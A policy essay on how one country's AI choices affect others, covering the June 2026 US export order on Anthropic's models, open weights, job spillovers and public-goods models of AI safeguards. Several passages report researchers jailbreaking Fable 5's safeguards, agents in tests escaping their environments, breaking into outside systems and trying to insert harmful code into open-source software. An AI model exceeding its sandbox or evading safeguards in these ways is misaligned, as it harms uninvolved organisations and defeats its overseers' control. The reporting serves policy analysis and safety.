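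One of the *AI 2027* forecasters disputed this in a forum discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. The forecaster argued that if research in the leading country ran at 100 times normal speed, other countries would still take months or years to reverse-engineer a new product, which would be obsolete by then. At that speed, a six-month lead equals about 50 years of ordinary progress. Forethought's author answered that other countries would also have strong AI, either bought from the leader or built a little later. The two disagree mainly about whether other countries would have comparable AI in time. That depends on whether the leader would sell it and how long its lead would last, and present lags of three to ten months are not enough to determine the answer.

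Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace raised a different problem in the same discussion. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States can't dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. The author conceded that the piece should have dealt with this, but replied that a country so far ahead would probably find a way to disable its rivals' weapons. Disabling them would be an act of aggression, so this route to dominance would no longer be peaceful.

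Forethought also considers whether one company could come to hold more capital than everyone else combined. A company with a monopoly on frontier AI might acquire $1 trillion of factories and robots and then double them every month for nine months, reaching $512 trillion against about $400 trillion for everyone else. Forethought first estimated that such capital would double about once a year after AGI. It later judged faster doubling more plausible, but still considers the outcome unlikely.

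If any of this happened, one government, bloc or company could overrule the rest. Rules would become the same everywhere only if the winner chose to impose its own. Countries could still use AI in different ways, as far as the winner allowed, and a country that no longer mattered economically could still run its own hospitals and schools.

Before that, countries would diverge, because in this model small early differences become enormous. Institutions would also affect which countries came out ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that authoritarian states might grow their industry faster by reinvesting more of their output or ignoring environmental rules, and so take power from democracies. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) describes two opposite outcomes of AGI for poorer countries. Expertise could become so cheap that location stops mattering, or production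 and power could gather in a few regions that no longer need anyone else's labour.

### Whether only the United States and China matter

*AI 2027* treats the United States and China as the only countries that matter. The usual reason for doing this is that one of them will probably reach superintelligence first and then be able to dominate every other country. The claim that one of them will be first is fairly strong, because compute is concentrated in those two countries.

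The conclusion that nobody else matters is weaker. A leader would still need chips from TSMC, which prints them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. In the LessWrong discussion, Forethought's author suggested that ASML could refuse a leader's terms and wait six months for a rival to catch up. The *AI 2027* forecaster thought a company with superintelligence would get round ASML by hacking it, buying it or hiring its suppliers. Forethought's author expected that to take months, which matters a good deal if the leader is only six months ahead.

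Other nuclear powers could also threaten to stop a rival they feared, and smaller states could choose which side to back. Even if two governments determine how the race ends, Brazil would still decide how to use AI in its courts in the meantime.

### When one global scenario is good enough

A single scenario describes the future well if one country determines the outcome for all the others. For that to happen, growth must accelerate sharply, the leader must pass half of world output, it must stop others from copying it, and nuclear-armed rivals must be unable to deter it. Nobody has good estimates of how likely any of these conditions is. If, for illustration, each had a 70% chance and they were independent, all four would hold about a quarter of the time. The combined probability would be higher than that because the conditions are not independent, and very fast growth would make the others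 easier to meet.

Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, written before GPT-5, explains why a clear winner is unusual. Nobody won the race for electricity or cars in a way that changed the balance of power. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or doesn't, whereas being two years behind in AI means having somewhat worse AI. The essay makes an exception for AI that improves itself very fast once it passes some threshold. A planner who expects AI to pass that threshold soon has good reason to base plans on the race to reach it.

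One scenario can also be enough for planning when a disaster would reach every country. If a superintelligent system escaped control and nobody could contain it, people in strictly regulated countries would suffer along with everyone else. The chance of preventing this would still depend on what happened in the few places able to build such a system.

Some practical questions depend only on what AI models can do. All health ministries can use the same forecast of when a freely downloadable model will be able to help someone make a pathogen, because the model is the same in every country. Each ministry would still need its own estimate of how many people in its country could act on that help.

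A single scenario may work over several decades even if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, since rich countries all ended up with electricity, cars and computers. But Henseke cites historical research in which adoption delays for major technologies differed by decades even among advanced economies. Whether AI will spread faster is one of the main disputes that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes. One side points out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months and expects very capable AI to remove the obstacles to its own spread. The other expects liability, regulatory approval and the need to build physical infrastructure to slow it down, however capable the models are.

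The review suggests that slow uptake now may not settle the dispute, since both sides would predict it. A government deciding this year how to train nurses or license AI in clinics will have to act before it knows which side is right.

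## How one country's AI choices affect others

Every country is already affected by AI decisions made in others. Here, a spillover means an effect of one country's AI activity or policy on another country. The standard example from economics is a factory that pollutes a shared river, harming people downstream who have no vote in the factory's town. Spillovers can also be beneficial, as when one country pays to develop a vaccine and others use the formula.

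Spillovers of activity occur when people's use of AI in one country affects other countries. They can cause harm (a hacking attack), spread knowledge (a published training method) or create competition (a cheaper rival product). Spillovers of policy occur when a government changes what its own companies may do. People abroad can then lose or gain something even though their own laws stay the same. A country under attack wants the other government to restrain the attackers, while a country that has lost a service wants the other government to lift a restriction.

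Governments have little incentive to consider effects on foreigners. Suppose a safeguard costs *c* and prevents harm worth *H*, and a share *s* of that harm would fall abroad. The safeguard is worth having if *H* > *c*, but a government that counts only harm to its own residents will adopt it only if (1 − *s*)*H* > *c*. With *H* = 100, *c* = 30 and *s* = 0.8, the government counts a benefit of 20 against a cost of 30 and rejects the safeguard. The same bias can make a government too strict, for example if it switches off a product to avoid a risk at home without counting the losses to foreign customers.

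### The June 2026 export order

In April 2026 Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so they could repair their systems before attackers found the same flaws. Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that the programme, Project Glasswing, eventually reached institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea.

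On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went on general sale. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way round those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government.

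At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own staff, from using either model inside or outside the United States. This seems to be the order that the Policy Center for the New South mentioned without a date. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. It had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models running.

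The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often sent such letters to sellers of chips and chip-making equipment for China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains, but never one this broad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

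Lutnick's stated reason matched the second ground. He feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to a Reuters report on the letter, which Dawn published as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But the order applied equally to Canadians, Japanese and Russians. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented and questions whether the law covers remote access. A customer in Paris who uses Fable 5 sends text to a server and gets text back, while the model stays where it is. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

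Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what evidence he had. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and were still in public use. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

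Anthropic obeyed but disputed the reasoning. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the bypass was narrow, that the flaws were minor and already known, and that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. In its later tests, Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, found the same vulnerabilities, and Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 produced the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but about 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from other companies, also asked for the order to be lifted.

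The government's account was different. In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy relays an official's claim to Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Both accounts could be true, because a company can be right that a flaw is common and still be slow to reassure a government that has just heard about it.

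Foreign governments had little say in the US export controls on Anthropic. Britain asked for an exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The EU negotiated with the White House because Anthropic could not restore access by itself. A European Commission spokesperson said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Newsday (2026) reported that at the G7 summit that week, President Macron welcomed the American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous, but called the response "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI.

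Others looked for substitutes. Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for its cyber defences. In India, proposals included a ₹500 billion annual fund for domestic AI and greater use of open and Chinese models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. Shares in Knowledge Atlas, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models, rose more than 30% on the Monday after the order, the day it released GLM-5.2. The order was meant to keep American capability from China's military intelligence, but it also gave Knowledge Atlas a selling point, and the company advertised its model as one that no government could withdraw.

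On 26 June Lutnick partly restored access by dropping the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. He left the controls on Fable 5 in place. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the listed companies and agencies were all American, so the French government's cyber defenders could not use Mythos 5, even though a French engineer at a listed organisation could use it again.

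Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after his first letter, and Fable 5 was back for users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had promised the US government early access to future models, along with staff and compute for testing them. It had also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but stops harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Programmers in Nairobi, for example, may therefore still run into refusals that result from a US dispute.

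*What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that the order probably did little short-term damage in Europe, because OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 remained on sale, open-weight models were only months behind, and few European public services depended on the two models. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, even thought Europe was better off without them. Cyber defence was the exception. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Mythos 5 in September, about ten weeks after the order ended (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). Accounts differ on whether ENISA was already using an earlier version in June or was still negotiating. The delay may have had other causes too, but the effect on defenders probably lasted longer than the order's 18 days.

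### Misuse launched from abroad

The order was a clumsy defence against a real kind of spillover. Someone in one country can rent an AI model in another and use it to steal money or spread lies in a third. The victims' government can investigate, but the suspect, the records and the model may all be outside its jurisdiction.

In August 2026, CERT-EU (2026), the cyber agency for the EU's own institutions, relayed a report from the monitoring company NewsGuard that Matryoshka, a Russia-linked influence operation, was spreading fabricated content to divide Germans ahead of September elections in Saxony-Anhalt, Berlin and Mecklenburg-Vorpommern. Generative AI makes such content cheap to produce, but this case does not show how much AI added to an operation that could have run without it. AI's contribution is generally hard to isolate because attackers hide their locations and tools.

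Countries can also disagree about what counts as misuse. Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic engineers help the US National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. The US government would call this defence, but for the targeted country it is a harmful spillover from American AI that American misuse filters will not stop.

### AI agents acting on foreign systems

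AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own over many steps, can cause harm across borders without anyone intending it. In the summer of 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran a hacking challenge for agents 122 times. In 10 of the runs, an agent went onto the live internet and took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its misuse filters switched off. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* reports that the gravest of these was an agent's attempt to slip harmful code into open-source software. Such code often ends up in products all over the world.

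Anthropic had made a similar discovery days earlier when it reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. In three incidents, a Claude model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

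The British institute's rate is about 8% of runs, and Anthropic's is about one incident per 47,000 runs. The institute's figure covers one difficult challenge in which agents could reach the internet, whereas Anthropic's covers everything it had run, presumably including many tests in sealed environments. Neither figure gives the rate in ordinary use, but they suggest that the risk depends heavily on the task and on whether the environment is sealed.

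CERT-EU listed an incident in which Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, escaped through a badly configured test environment and reached external resources. Such an incident crosses borders whenever the machine the agent reaches is in another country. The victim has no warning and no contract with the developer, and the people best placed to stop the agent are those running it. In the British case, the testers contained the incident about an hour after discovering it.

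### Weights that nobody can recall

The June order worked within hours because Anthropic held the only working copies of Fable 5. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, thousands of people could have downloaded them by the 12th, and Lutnick could not have cut off access by writing to one company. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that American export restrictions have so far not covered published weights, because nobody can practically contain their distribution after release.

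A developer that runs its own model can also repair it. Anthropic took about two weeks to train the filter against the Amazon technique, and the updated filter applied to every Fable 5 customer from 1 July. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but users don't have to switch, and anyone with the skills can retrain the old version to remove its refusals. A developer in Hangzhou or Paris that publishes a model's weights therefore makes that choice for every other country, including those whose governments would have refused.

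A government that wrongly withdraws a closed model can reverse its decision, as Washington did after 18 days, but a developer cannot recall a dangerous model once its weights are published. That is a reason to demand more evidence of safety before publishing weights than before selling access. It does not justify banning publication altogether, because most published models are not dangerous and some users need a model that nobody can withdraw.

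The hacking danger from a published AI model can also shrink with time, because the model becomes less useful to attackers once software companies have fixed the flaws it can find. Time may help less with biology, since vaccines and detection systems take longer to build than software patches, and a model that could help someone make a pathogen in 2027 could still do so in 2032.

The spread of open-weight models is easier to measure than any harm from them. In the week of the order, Chinese companies made the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many models, according to Gordon. Price explains part of this. A million tokens (chunks of text) of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5, about 14 times as much. OpenRouter's customers are not the whole market, but these figures suggest that American restrictions on American models are unlikely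 to control what a start-up in Jakarta uses. Some American politicians have proposed restricting foreign open-weight models as well, which could change what companies in the United States use but would not remove copies elsewhere.

### Pressure to loosen the rules

Competition alone can also lead a government to change its rules. Officials may weaken a safeguard they consider useful if they believe it will slow their companies down and fear falling behind a rival country.

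In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to submit their models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release. Chatham House reports that an earlier version set the period at 90 days and that it was shortened after lobbying. It also says the administration favors light regulation in general partly because it fears losing the American lead over China. No one can say how much of the cut was due to that fear and how much to companies that wanted to sell sooner.

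The size of the American lead helps explain the argument's appeal. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier. A 90-day wait would use up roughly three-quarters of that lead, and a 30-day wait about a quarter.

That arithmetic overstates how much testing sets a country back, however. A company can keep using a new model internally while the government tests it, and can start training the next one. The company loses 90 days of sales. Chatham House makes a related criticism, that restricting models just before release does not slow development at the frontier. If so, pre-release testing shortens a country's lead by much less than 90 days, and the competitive case for dropping it is weaker than officials may think. The competitive case for dropping rules that limit research itself is stronger.

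Competitive pressure does not always prevent restrictions, either. Less than two weeks after signing the shortened order, the same administration took two American models off the market over a security concern, partly out of fear of a foreign rival. The cybersecurity experts then cited competition in arguing for a reversal, writing that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind and that defenders needed the best tools.

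### Jobs that depend on foreign customers

A country can lose jobs to AI without adopting it. If an American insurer replaces a contractor's call centre in Manila with a voice agent, the insurer and its customers keep the savings while workers in the Philippines lose their jobs. The Philippine government has to pay for retraining but cannot tax the insurer's gain to fund it.

Employment in an export industry is roughly the volume of work foreign clients buy multiplied by the labour each unit takes. If AI cuts the labour per unit by 30%, employment falls unless clients buy at least 43% more, since 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43. They may do so if the work gets much cheaper. For example, a company that used to answer only complaints by phone might start offering advice as well. Growth in demand will probably differ between industries, and it can't be judged from headcounts alone, because contracts also depend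 on exchange rates and clients' budgets.

Exporters are also adopting AI themselves, partly to keep their contracts. Anthropic announced that Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company that does computing work for clients around the world, has agreed to give Claude to 50,000 employees across 56 countries and to build Claude-based products for banks, hospitals and public bodies. The company could end up employing more or fewer people as a result. Its workers will also be affected by decisions made in the United States. If their daily work had relied on Fable 5 in June, Washington's order would have interrupted it, regardless of India's own rules.

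India's size gives it some bargaining power with American AI companies. A small country that earns much of its foreign income from back-office work has less, and may have to deal with the effects of AI adoption in New York or London before its own hospitals and schools have gained much from it.

### Spillovers that help

Security research from Project Glasswing has benefited people who never had access to Mythos. Techzine reported that the model had identified more than 10,000 critical software flaws in a month. Earlier testing had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD and a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD, both free operating systems. Once volunteers fix such a flaw, every user who installs the update is safer, whatever country they live in. Anthropic has also allowed its partners to share findings with regulators, open-source developers and others outside the programme.

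A software flaw still has to be repaired after it is found, and a published repair can show attackers where the weakness was. Organisations that update slowly may therefore be worse off for a while. If those organisations are concentrated in poorer countries, a discovery that protects one country exposes another.

Safety tests done in one country can also inform others. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published results for a newer version of Claude Mythos on two simulated networks it uses to measure hacking skill. According to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, the model broke through one network in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10, and no model had broken through the second network before. A ministry without its own testers can read those results for free. The institute also helped test Fable 5's safeguards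 before launch.

This benefit depends on companies' goodwill. In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute, and Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported British fears that only Washington would review frontier models in future. Every country that relies on published British tests would then lose a source of evidence too.

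Countries may be able to share methods for longer than they can share access to AI models. After the June dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, the techniques that get a model past its safeguards. It scores how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Any government can adopt or change the scale. It would have given Washington and Anthropic a common vocabulary in June, but someone else needs to check it because it was drafted by companies whose products it would judge.

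Knowledge can also spread to other countries without its owner's consent. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Chinese companies of distilling their models, and the French AI and Digital Council (2026) thinks Chinese laboratories almost certainly closed much of the gap with American models this way. This hurts the American companies, but it is also part of the reason a Kenyan developer can get a capable model so cheaply.

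Chinese AI models can also help Americans. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in its defence, according to Constellation Research. The developer had released GLM-5.2 three days after the American order of 12 June.

### How well a border can stop each channel

The table ranks the five harmful channels from the easiest to the hardest to stop at a border. The order is a judgement based on the cases above, and different cases could change it.

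| Rank | Channel | What the country where it starts can do | What the affected country can do at its own border |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misuse launched from abroad | Have developers close accounts, if the model is closed | Block services and remove fake accounts |
| 2 | AI agents acting on foreign systems | Require sealed tests and close monitoring | Very little; each organisation has to protect its own systems |
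| 3 | Published weights | Stop publication beforehand; nothing afterwards | Forbid law-abiding companies to use the model |
| 4 | Competitive pressure on rules | Slow its own companies | Nothing; the government can only decide to bear the cost |
| 5 | Job losses in service-exporting countries | Discourage automation, against its own interest | Nothing; the work stops arriving |

Even the leading AI countries cannot fully keep their models' capabilities within their borders. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models in China, yet both say that Chinese laboratories have trained on their outputs. Blocking users by nationality was harder still in June, when the only block Anthropic could put in place quickly also shut out its American customers.

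Published weights rank third because a ban still has some effect on law-abiding companies. A German bank would stop using a banned model, but criminals would not, and one in another country could still use it against the bank's customers.

The last two channels are at the bottom because customs officers and network filters have nothing to intercept. Officials in one country shorten a testing period after reading about progress in another, or a client in London lets a contract in Manila expire. A trade agreement might soften the second effect, and a government that expects it can start retraining people early, but neither would keep the contract from ending.

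## Which safeguards work when only some countries adopt them

A country can stop few of these effects at its border, so a government considering a safeguard needs to know how much protection it will get if its neighbours do nothing. That depends on how the countries' efforts combine. Economists have studied this question for decades for other dangers, such as epidemics and ozone depletion.

Economists treat shared protection as a public good, which means that one country's benefit doesn't reduce the others' and that nobody can exclude countries that didn't contribute. Every country therefore has a reason to free-ride on the others' contributions. Theorists used to assume that the amount of a public good was the sum of everybody's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other possibilities. The smallest contribution may set the amount, as when each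 person looks after one link of a chain, or only the largest may count, as when several people try for a prize that would benefit everybody and one success is enough.

The economist Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applied these ideas to countries, and a review by Anomaly (2009) sets out his examples. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link problem because the virus can return from the last country that still has it. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot problem because one country with a good enough missile system would save the rest. Protecting the ozone layer is an additive problem because a tonne of ozone-destroying chemicals does the same damage wherever a factory releases it.

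### Protection as the least, the greatest or the sum

Suppose three countries make efforts of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 towards the same safeguard, where 1 is as much as any country could usefully do. The table shows how much protection they get and what another 0.1 of effort from each country would add.

| Type of problem | Protection | 0.1 more from the first country | 0.1 more from the second | 0.1 more from the third |
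|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | min(0.9, 0.5, 0.2) = 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Best-shot | max(0.9, 0.5, 0.2) = 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive | 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In a weakest-link problem, raising the first country's effort from 0.9 to 1.0 adds no protection, while the same increase in the third country would raise protection by half. In a best-shot problem, the first country should concentrate on its own work, and the other two countries' work has so far added no protection. In an additive problem, it doesn't matter which country makes the effort, so the countries should start where it is cheapest.

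Many real problems fall somewhere in between. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) covers "weaker-link" problems, in which the lowest effort counts most but the others also count. If, for illustration, the lowest effort has a weight of 0.6, the middle one 0.3 and the highest 0.1, protection is 0.36. The most careful country's extra effort now has some value, but raising it by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to protection, compared with 0.06 for the same increase by the least careful country.

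Incentives also differ. In a weakest-link problem, the country making the least effort can't rely on the others, because cutting back further would lower its own protection. In a best-shot problem, each country can wait for another to act. Suppose a safety tool costs 15 and would be worth 10 to each of three countries. None would pay for it alone, although it would be worth 30 to them together. Even if it cost only 6, each might hold back in the hope that another would build it.

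Hirshleifer concluded that people undersupply weakest-link goods less than ordinary additive goods, and best-shot goods more. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments in which participants chose one after another. The results strongly matched the theory for all three types of good.

Countries in a patchwork transition are much less alike than players in an experiment, and some can't afford to do their share. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett describes how this nearly prevented the eradication of smallpox, which still killed 1.5 to 2 million people in 1967. About $100 million of international assistance over roughly ten years saved about $1.35 billion a year, a return of 459 to 1 at a discount rate of 3%. Yet voluntary contributions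 were small, and the poor countries that still had the disease paid two-thirds of the cost of eliminating it. A rich country facing a weakest-link problem may do best to pay for effort abroad, but even an enormous return does not guarantee that it will.

### Risks that add up and risks that overlap

For a disaster that would harm every country, probabilities are easier to work with than amounts of effort. Suppose three countries each have an independent 2% chance a year of causing one. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98<sup>3</sup>, or 5.88%. If one country halves its own chance without the others' cooperation, the total falls by about a sixth, to 1 − 0.99 × 0.98<sup>2</sup>, or 4.92%.

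If the countries' risks are perfectly correlated, a single hidden cause, with a 2% chance of being present each year, would trigger a disaster in all three countries or in none. The total risk is then 2% instead of 5.88%, but a country that halves its own chance does not lower that total, because the other two will trigger the disaster anyway. Correlation therefore reduces the total risk but makes one country's caution less useful. When risks are only partly correlated, a safeguard helps to the extent that it removes a risk other countries are not also running.

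AI systems in different countries may share some vulnerabilities. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a survey of research in AI safety and AI ethics, relays the concern that agents built partly on the same components could have the same weaknesses. The evidence is thin, as the survey found only six papers connecting the two fields on the collective safety of many AI systems. If a clinic in Kampala and a bank in Frankfurt both run software based on Qwen, a hidden flaw in the model would affect both. A shared component can also help, because a repair by its developer can protect all its users at once, as Anthropic's filter for Fable 5 did.

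*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) uses a simple game to examine how overlap affects incentives. Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs a better successor. A player who starts gains 1, and the other gains nothing from it. Each process also does expected damage *r* to both players. The table shows one player's result when *r* = 1.5.

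| | If the other player goes ahead | If the other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Risks add up: go ahead | −2 | −0.5 |
| Risks add up: hold back | −1.5 | 0 |
| Risks overlap completely: go ahead | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Risks overlap completely: hold back | −1.5 | 0 |

If the two players' risks add together, going ahead changes a player's own result by 1 − *r*, whatever the other player does. When *r* is above 1, both players hold back out of self-interest. When it is below 0.5, both go ahead and both gain. Between 0.5 and 1 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both go ahead although both would be better off if neither did.

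If the damage overlaps completely, a player who expects the other to go ahead will suffer it anyway, and so may as well take the benefit. Conitzer compares this to two tenants sharing a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if living there alone, but once one tenant does, the other gains nothing by abstaining. He finds it odd that anyone would end up in this situation, but suggests that people could drift into it after getting used to smaller candles.

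He thinks the truth is probably between the two extremes. He doesn't calculate those cases, but the game extends to them easily. If a share *ρ* of the risk overlaps, a player who follows the other adds damage of (1 − *ρ*)*r*. With *r* = 1.5, holding back is still better even when the other player goes ahead, as long as *ρ* is below one-third. A government deciding whether to race would need a rough estimate of that share, which nobody has measured.

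*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. In this model, a larger shared catastrophe deters neither side and even widens the range of conditions in which deploying an unsafe system is rational. Well-designed private liability does deter deployment, probably because it falls on the company responsible, while a catastrophe hurts both sides whoever causes it. Liability would have to affect the company before the disaster, since lawsuits might be impossible after a large enough one.

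### Five safeguards and their types

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, matched the three types to parts of AI safety. They treat basic safety capabilities and monitoring, wherever people develop or deploy AI, as a weakest-link problem. They treat breakthroughs in areas such as formal verification (mathematically proving that a program behaves as specified) as a best-shot problem. Shared standards for safety assessments need everyone's combined effort. They add that a government can waste time by negotiating over something it could do alone or by acting alone on something that requires others.

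That is a useful start, but one safeguard often includes steps of different types, as some below do. The classification is a judgement, and the reasons for it follow the table.

| Safeguard | Closest type | Benefit to a country that acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on AI in hiring and policing | None; the benefit stays local | Nearly all of it |
| Finding software flaws | Best-shot | All of it, and other countries gain too |
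| Installing the repairs | Mostly local, partly weaker-link | Most of it |
| Screening orders for dangerous biological material | Between additive and weakest-link | Some at first, probably less over time |
| Preventing loss of control | Additive if risks are independent, weakest-link if they overlap | In proportion to the risk it removes |
| Alignment research | Best-shot for the discovery, additive for its use | Depends on whether others adopt the method |

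*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) notes that AI systems now screen job applicants and increasingly play a part in policing. If France stops its police from arresting people based on faulty face matches, people in France are safer whether or not Brazil does the same. Likewise, the EU's decision to defer its high-risk duties to late 2027 delays protection mainly for people in the EU.

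A government doesn't need a global argument for rules that protect people's rights, since protecting its own residents is reason enough. One could still argue that everybody benefits when any country adopts such rules. Barrett makes a similar case for human rights in general, on the grounds that people elsewhere sympathise with the victims. Anomaly rejects it because covering up an abuse would then do as much good as preventing it.

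Finding a software flaw is a best-shot problem. Once Claude Mythos had found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, nobody else needed to look for it. But other countries benefit only if the finder reports the flaw. A government that keeps a flaw secret to use for hacking leaves its own residents exposed too.

Every organisation has to install the repair itself, and most of the benefit stays with the organisation that does. A hospital that updates its systems promptly is much safer than one that doesn't, even in a country where most hospitals don't. But attackers can use one hacked computer to reach others, so the least careful organisations still put the rest at risk.

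Best-shot goods also tend to meet the needs of whoever pays for them. An American charity funded the polio vaccines, which protected children all over the world. But in 2000, only 10% of the world's health research money went to the 90% of the disease burden that falls on the poorest people, according to a source that Barrett quotes for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods. AI-assisted searches could follow the same pattern. A company with a frontier model will probably check the software that American banks use long before it checks a payroll system used only by Ugandan ministries.

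Companies that make DNA to order can check what is being ordered and by whom. Barrett classes defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link problem, because a pathogen released in one country puts all the others at risk. He expects governments to spend too little on preventing an attack and more on limiting its damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

How well partial screening works depends on what the attacker knows. Suppose eight of ten sellers screen their orders. An attacker who knows which sellers don't screen will succeed every time, even if a ninth starts. An attacker who picks a seller at random will fail on the first try 80% of the time, or 90% if a ninth starts. Screening by some countries is therefore worth having now, particularly if sellers report suspicious orders to the police. It will probably become less useful as attackers learn which sellers don't screen, which is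 a reason to help the remaining countries start screening soon.

**Loss of control** would mean that people could no longer correct or shut down a very capable AI system. Blomquist and colleagues rightly argue that unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone, but their conclusion that this is a weakest-link problem follows only if the risks from different developers overlap. If the risks are independent, each developer's caution lowers the total, and the riskiest developer's caution lowers it most. For example, if three developers have independent yearly risks of 4%, 1% and 1%, the total is 5.91%. Halving the largest risk lowers the total to 3.95%, while halving one of the smaller risks lowers it to 5.44%.

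*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programmes have far too little compute to build a frontier model. For now the risk comes mainly from the United States and China, so a safeguard adopted by only those two countries would cover most of it. As training gets cheaper, other countries will account for more of the risk.

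Preventing loss of control may also require developers to refrain from some activities altogether. Barrett covers this "mutual restraint" in its own chapter, separate from the three types. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risk of extinction from AI, propose such restraint in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). Their proposed agreement would halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available.

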